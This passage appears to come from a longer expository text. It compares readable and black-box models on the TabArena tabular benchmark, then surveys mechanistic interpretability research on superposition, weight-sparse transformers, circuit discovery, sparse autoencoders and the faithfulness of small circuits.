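None of the 16 methods is a black box, so the results don't measure how much accuracy an analyst gives up by choosing a readable model. The regression ranking may also depend partly on artificial data. Billa and colleagues say they removed synthetic tables, but a later survey of benchmark data found 118 tables generated from physics equations and 62 from a family of test functions, most of them in PMLB. If all 180 are among PMLB's 271 regression tables, removing them would leave 91, not 137.

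### TabArena and its two yardsticks

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built on that survey to create *TabArena*, a benchmark that puts readable models and black boxes through the same tests. They went through 1,053 data sets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, artificial data, images converted into tables, and tables with fewer than 500 training cases. The remaining data sets have between 748 and 150,000 cases and cover subjects such as bankruptcy, hospital readmission and house prices. The outcome is a class in 38 of them and a quantity in 13. Developers can submit new models to a public leaderboard.

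Each table has one measure of error. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is 1 − AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case below a random negative one. For outcomes with three or more classes, it is log loss, which is large when a model gives the true class a low probability. For numerical outcomes, it is root mean squared error (RMSE).

The leaderboard summarises these errors in two main ways. *Improvability* is how much lower the best method's error is, as a percentage of the model's own error:

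improvability = (model's error − lowest error) / model's error × 100%

If a model has an AUC of 0.80 and the best method has 0.84, their errors are 0.20 and 0.16, and the model's improvability is 20%. The leaderboard averages improvability over all tables, and lower is better.

*Elo* comes from chess and depends only on who wins. The ratings R of two models give the expected chance that A has a lower error than B:

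P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

TabArena rates models by Elo, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1,000. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of their comparisons, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. A win by a thousandth of AUC counts as much as a win by a tenth, so Elo shows how consistently one model beats another but is a poor measure of how much the difference matters.

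### What tuning and ensembling add

Erickson and colleagues tested most methods in three versions. Even the "default" version is usually an ensemble, because the software fits the method eight times, leaving out a different eighth of the training cases each time, and averages the eight models. They cite Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 paper for this. For the "tuned" version, they also tried 200 random settings and kept the one that did best in cross-validation. For the "tuned and ensembled" version, they took a weighted average of models with different settings.

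These Elo ratings are from the benchmark's launch in 2025. LightGBM and CatBoost are programs that train boosted trees, and RealMLP is a neural network.

| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 | 1,292 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 |
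| Linear | 856 | 882 | 919 |

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM scored almost the same. Tuning then raised LightGBM by 244 points and the EBM by only 34, and ensembling added another 82 for LightGBM and 56 for the EBM. The EBM probably gained less from tuning because an additive model has less to tune. Its variants probably also learn similar curves, which would limit the gain from ensembling, since averaging helps only to the extent that the models' predictions differ. The test was fair to the EBM, as its developers supplied the range of settings to search and a few of its fits ran past the one-hour limit that applied to the other methods.

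The three leading entries in 2025 were ensembles of LightGBM and two neural networks, RealMLP and TabM. Without ensembling, all three would have ranked below CatBoost. Ensembling also slowed prediction. For RealMLP, the median time per 1,000 cases rose from about half a second to ten seconds. An ensemble of all the methods did better than any single one.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

By 2026, tabular foundation models had taken the top places on the leaderboard. These are neural networks that developers train once, on a huge number of tables, to fill in missing outcomes. Given a new table, the model reads the rows with known outcomes and predicts the rest without refitting. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose first training stage used 32 million artificial tables (500,000 steps with 64 tables per step), each generated from a random causal graph.

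A model like this is extremely hard to interpret. TabAbax has about 29 million parameters, none of which were fitted to the bank's table. Readers can't inspect a curve for balance, because the network uses all the labelled rows each time it makes a prediction.

Cheng and colleagues print the full 99-entry TabArena leaderboard from October 2026. The table below shows a selection of those entries, with separate Elo ratings for predicting classes and predicting quantities. XGBoost is another program for boosted trees.

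| Entry | Elo, all 51 tables | Improvability | Elo, classes | Elo, quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 | 3.3% | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 17.1% | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, default | 1,209 | 20.8% | 1,225 | 1,212 |
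| EBM, default | 1,192 | 22.2% | 1,245 | 1,043 |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 28.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% | 1,070 | 435 |

At these ratings, the default EBM beats default XGBoost in about 47% of comparisons. The best EBM entry beats the best LightGBM entry in 29% and Kumo-Tabular in fewer than 2%. APLR, another largely additive method, is rated lower than the EBM, at 1,185. The EBM still predicts about as well as untuned boosted trees, but the best models now rank far ahead of both.

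The best models also pulled further ahead of ordinary black boxes. Between the 2025 and 2026 tables, improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6% for the ensembled EBM and from 8.3% to 17.1% for LightGBM. Improvability rises whenever someone submits a better model, so neither method necessarily got worse. The EBM trails LightGBM by 3.5 points of improvability and Kumo-Tabular by 16. Readability can explain only part of the 16-point gap, because LightGBM isn't readable and still trails Kumo-Tabular by nearly 13 points. Some of the foundation models' lead may come from what they learned on other tables, and these results don't rule out that a readable model could also benefit from such training.

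Elo ratings from different dates are also hard to compare, because a rating depends on which other models are in the pool. The EBM was 240 points behind LightGBM in 2025 and 156 behind in 2026, but the smaller gap doesn't show that the EBM improved.

The results for each type of outcome are more informative than the overall figures. When the task is to predict a class, the default EBM is slightly ahead of default XGBoost, and even a linear model beats the default random forest more often than not. When the task is to predict a quantity, the default EBM beats default XGBoost only about 27% of the time, and the linear model almost never beats the forest. The ratings for quantities are rough because they come from only 13 tables, but the pattern fits Billa and colleagues' finding that the choice of method matters more for predicting quantities, while several methods do almost equally well on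 many classification tables.

Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a newer leaderboard, dated November 16, with 109 entries. An updated LimiX-2 was first at about 1,998, followed by Kumo-Tabular at about 1,971. Neuralk-AI's own foundation model, Seldon, was fourth at 1,904. The order at the top had changed within weeks, but the top four's confidence intervals overlap, so their exact order means little.

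Kumo-Tabular's lead over boosted trees looks smaller on BeyondArena, a broader benchmark with 142 tables. Some of its tests require predictions about later periods or about groups absent from the training data. Cheng and colleagues report scores of 1,429 for Kumo-Tabular and 1,150 for ensembled LightGBM, so the foundation model should win about 83% of comparisons, compared with 96% on TabArena. Their BeyondArena results don't include an EBM, but the best linear model scores 908, well below LightGBM.

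### What the averages hide

Whether an improvability of 20% is a serious loss depends on the dataset, as the 2025 scores of the tuned and ensembled EBM and LightGBM show. The last two columns compare the EBM with the best single method at the time.

| Data set and measure | EBM | LightGBM | Best single method | EBM's improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO loans, AUC | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 1% |
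| Credit card default, AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 2% |
| Use of restaurant and shop coupons, AUC | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 | 23% |
| Airline satisfaction, AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 64% |
| Health insurance expenses, RMSE | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,499 | 0% |
| Miami house prices, RMSE | 9,823 | 7,961 | 7,711 | 22% |
| Protein structure, RMSE | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 31% |

The airline data have by far the highest improvability, but the EBM already orders 98.6% of pairs of passengers correctly, and the best method raises this to 99.5%. The difference would hardly matter to an airline choosing which passengers to send an apology. In screening for a dangerous fault, a similar reduction of nearly two thirds in the share of wrongly ordered pairs could matter a great deal. Improvability treats the two cases alike because it doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake.

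On the FICO data, the error falls only from 0.201 to 0.199. If most of that error is noise that no model could remove, even a model that captured everything predictable would reduce the EBM's error by only a small percentage. The percentage therefore tends to be small on noisy tables and large on ones where predictions are already almost perfect. It also doesn't measure how many of a lender's decisions would change, because AUC measures the whole ranking of applicants and the lender accepts or rejects them at one cut-off.

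On yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM usually loses very little accuracy. Across 29 of these tables, the ensembled EBM had a higher AUC than ensembled LightGBM on six, the same AUC to three decimal places on four, and a lower AUC on 19. Its median shortfall was 0.002, much less than the 0.017 that Selbæk and Hammer measured between black boxes and a simpler GAM. It fell short by more than 0.005 on seven tables, and the largest gap was 0.038, on the coupon data. An analyst can't assume that the gap will be small on a new table, but can easily fit both models to find out.

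The EBM loses more accuracy when the target is a quantity. On seven of 12 such tables, its RMSE was between 8% and 33% higher than LightGBM's. The largest gap was on measurements of the sound made by aircraft wing sections, where the linear model had an error of 4.74, the EBM 1.94, LightGBM 1.45 and the best single method 1.07. An EBM with pair terms can't represent an effect that depends on three features at once, and such effects are easier to detect when measurements have little noise. This fits Rudin's argument that simple models do best on noisy problems, although the benchmark doesn't measure noise directly.

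All these tests use the tables as they are. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that constructing better features could change the ranking.

### Whether averaged EBMs are still additive

The EBM scores in TabArena come from averages of several EBMs. When the target is a quantity, the averaged model is still readable, because the average of eight additive models is another additive model. Its curve for each feature is the average of the eight curves. This also holds for tuned ensembles, which take a weighted average.

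For yes-or-no outcomes, whether an average of EBMs is still an additive model depends on what the software averages. Suppose one EBM gives log-odds of 4 if a customer has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and another gives 4 if the customer is new and 0 otherwise. Averaging the log-odds gives an ordinary additive model, in which a missed payment adds 2 and being new adds 2, regardless of the other feature.

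AutoGluon, the software TabArena uses, averages probabilities instead. For a customer with neither feature, both EBMs predict 50%, and the log-odds of the average are 0. With one of the two features, the predictions are 98.2% and 50%, which average to 74.1%, or log-odds of 1.05. With both features, the log-odds are 4. The second feature adds 2.95 when the first is present but only 1.05 when it is absent. Averaging has created an interaction that neither EBM contained, so no pair of single-feature curves can describe the averaged model exactly.

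The distortion is small if the EBMs nearly agree, as eight fits to overlapping data often do. An analyst who needs exact curves can average log-odds and check whether the AUC falls. Pair terms are a bigger practical problem. If each of the eight EBMs has ten pair terms, and the pairs differ between models, the average has up to 80 surfaces to inspect. It is still additive in its terms, but few people would read them all. A single EBM avoids this problem, though it is probably a little less accurate than the leaderboard suggests.

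### Measuring how readable a model is

The leaderboard doesn't score readability. Billa and colleagues instead use structural proxies, such as the number of nonzero weights in a linear model or the number of leaves in a tree. They also group their methods by Lipton's three senses of interpretability, but they don't rank readability across the groups because they see no consistent and objective way to compare, say, a tree with 20 leaves and a GAM with 12 curves.

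Even within one group, a model's size is a weak guide to how well people understand it. Symbolic regression on the orbit transformer recovered formulas that included cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which is as compact as Newton's law and takes a person seconds to calculate, but explains nothing about gravity. A tree with four leaves is also hard to interpret if it splits on principal components that nobody can name. Counting parts measures how long it takes to work through a model, which is only one of the things people want from a readable model.

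Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) measured explainability more directly in *It's Just Not That Simple*, by testing people on models of two public policy problems. They asked participants to predict a model's output, identify its most important feature, and say how well they felt they understood it. Black boxes were about as explainable as the models usually called interpretable. Bell and colleagues suggest this is because interpretable models may be less self-explanatory than researchers assume, and because extra information about a model may confuse people.

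This is a good reason not to assume that people will understand a model just because it has few parts. It is weaker evidence that a black box can replace a readable model, because a rough grasp of the model is enough for these tasks. Someone can correctly name a forest's most important feature from a summary that leaves out most of what the forest does. Finding the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, however, required noticing that one of 56 terms moved the prediction in the wrong direction.

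How a model is displayed also affects how well people perform tasks with it, as in the earlier comparison of conditional curves with heatmaps of pair terms. A fair comparison of readability would therefore need to fix both the model and the display. It would also need tasks that match the intended use, because a loan officer who must explain one refusal and a doctor who must find a dangerous error need different things from the same plots.

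## Accuracy and readability inside neural networks

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. The foundation models that lead TabArena are neural networks, but most of this research studies transformers trained on text or code. Some of it measures how much predictive accuracy is lost when a network is made more readable.

### More features than dimensions

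Each neuron in a network outputs a number called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a network by finding out what activates each one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call such neurons *polysemantic*. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. Between layers, a transformer keeps its information in a list of numbers called the residual stream. No step of the calculation gives special treatment to the individual numbers in this list, so, as with the factors of a matrix, there is little reason to expect any one of them to mean something by itself.

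The neurons inside a layer do have fixed axes, because a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on each neuron separately. They can still mix concepts, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. (In this field a feature is a concept that the network represents, not a column of a table.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a small network that squeezes a list of features f into a shorter list x and then rebuilds it:

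x = Wf

rebuilt f = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Suppose there are three features but x has only two numbers, and b is zero. The network can give the features the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, x is (1, 0) and Wᵀx is (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU removes the negative numbers, so the network recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If the first two features are both present, it gets (0.5, 0.5, 0), with each at half strength. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Each feature changes the first number in x, so that number doesn't correspond to a single concept.

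Elhage and colleagues use the term *superposition* for a network representing more features than it has dimensions. When features were common, their network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. As features became rarer, it represented more of them in the same two dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the interference between features as a distortion that results when networks gain capacity this way.

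Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this mixing in a network trained on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, only 8 of which could be active at a time. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each ordinary neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and each sparse neuron was spread over about 20 ordinary ones. One ordinary neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This fits the idea that ordinary networks are compressed versions of larger, sparser ones, although here the researchers compressed the layer deliberately.

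### Training with mostly zero weights

A circuit, like the one Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic, is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. In the most detailed circuits, the nodes are single neurons or other single numbers, and the edges are the weights that connect them. Nearly every weight in an ordinary network is nonzero, so even a few dozen neurons can have thousands of edges.

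In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose neurons have only a few connections each. The networks learned to predict the next token (a word, symbol or fragment) in Python code. After each training update, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest networks.

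To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For example, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with a double one. The search for each task's circuit works as follows:

1. Give every node a switch. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training data.
2. Adjust the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node left on.
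3. Take the smallest circuit that reaches a log loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
4. Count the circuit's edges, and average the counts over the 20 tasks.

The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense network (one trained without the restriction) that predicted code about equally well. Gao and colleagues also tried switching off only the circuit. The network then did badly on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

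### Two circuits in full

The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first layer process the token that opens the string. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. A positive value makes the network predict a double closing mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

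Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket averages over 10. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full network makes this mistake on long lists, and found that dense networks of similar ability do too. The explanation correctly predicted errors on inputs outside the original task, which is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size.

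### The frontier and its price

Gao and colleagues then varied the number of zero weights and the size of the network. With the total number of weights fixed, more zeros gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a larger network gave smaller circuits and better predictions. A larger network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

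At any given size, then, making a network easier to interpret reduces its accuracy, but using a bigger network can avoid some of the loss. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar when they limited the number of active neurons instead of weights. Across 35 small networks, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 reduced accuracy about as much as making the layers 2.3 times wider increased it. Their main sparse network had eight times as many neurons as the dense network with the same prediction error, but its neurons were easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse network and 61% for the dense one, where chance is 50%.

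Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense networks of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered irregularly among them. The researchers also had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce interpretable versions of the most capable models, but they hope it can produce interpretable models at the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

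Starting from a trained network would take much less computation. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a trained weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. SVD would also split the matrix, but each of its components would connect to almost every input and output. At equal fidelity to the original network, their circuits generally had fewer edges than those from methods that train a replacement.

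Deleting weights after training seems to help less. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier and retrained the rest. The pruned networks' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole network did. They had slightly more nodes than the original network's circuits, which used 15% of all nodes on average. This raises a doubt about the 16-fold figure, which counts edges, because any part of a network with few weights will tend to have few edges.

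### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tried to explain one weight at a time across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules describing those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

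To test a rule, they restored the removed weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed only if this undid at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would undo all the damage without explaining anything. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on new text, and the share whose rule passed reliably over ten further samples.

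| Network | Passed on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives only the more favorable figures, 17–35% for sparse networks and 5–9% for dense ones.

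The two story networks give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. About 98% of the sparse network's weights are zero, so out of every 1,000 weights, about 20 are nonzero. Of those, 2 have a reliable rule and 18 do not. In the dense network, all 1,000 are nonzero, and 15 have a reliable rule while 985 do not. The sparse network is easier to read mostly because it has far fewer weights to explain.

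The rules specify when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can express little beyond the identity of a few neighbouring tokens, so some unexplained weights may have simple roles that the rules can't describe. The rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four networks stayed the same.

### Leaving the network unchanged

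*Sparse autoencoders* are meant to undo superposition without retraining the network. An autoencoder learns a set of directions from the activations at one point in the network, often several times as many directions as there are dimensions. It then rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few of these directions, perhaps 64. Analysts interpret the directions as features. The original network keeps all its accuracy, but the features describe only the rebuilt activations.

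Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much is missing. In many language models, a few enormous activations put most of the variation along the first principal component. An autoencoder that gets this one direction right scores well whatever else it misses:

share unexplained overall ≈ (1 − w) × share unexplained outside the first component

where w is the first component's share of the variation. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of what lay outside the first component. Across the models tested, they missed between 12% and 33%.

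Delisle and Tan also put the rebuilt activations back into the network and measured how much its log loss rose. Handling the first component separately reduced this rise by up to 44%, with the same number of active directions. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from how the autoencoder was trained rather than from sparsity itself.

The features were often unstable. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the most influence on predictions had no match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start. Separating out the first component removed most of these mismatches in the top 50, but only 44% to 68% of all features had a match.

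Korznikov and colleagues could check learned features against a known answer because each layer of their sparse network adds up a few fixed directions. An autoencoder rebuilt one layer's output with an error of only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction and the nearest learned one was 0.465. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. As with matrix factors, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that its parts are the right ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, which would make training an autoencoder unnecessary for some purposes.

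### Whether a small circuit is the real one

A small, easy-to-follow circuit may not be the one the network uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on three language tasks. Sparse networks had clearly smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but the difference was weaker and less consistent on the third. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the reduction can't come only from having fewer weights. This partly addresses the doubt raised by Zhang's results.

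But when Drori applied the same search to a nonsensical task, producing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, it found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The search can evidently assemble a circuit for something the network was never trained to do.

In another test, the network had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The sentences used to find the circuits always had one male and one female name, so either matching the gender of the first name or taking the opposite of the second name's gender gave the right pronoun. When both names had the same gender, the full network was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits used the second rule, which the full network can't have been relying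 on.

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to training with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test of faithfulness is imperfect and that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. Nobody in these studies tested whether other people could use a circuit to predict what the network would do.
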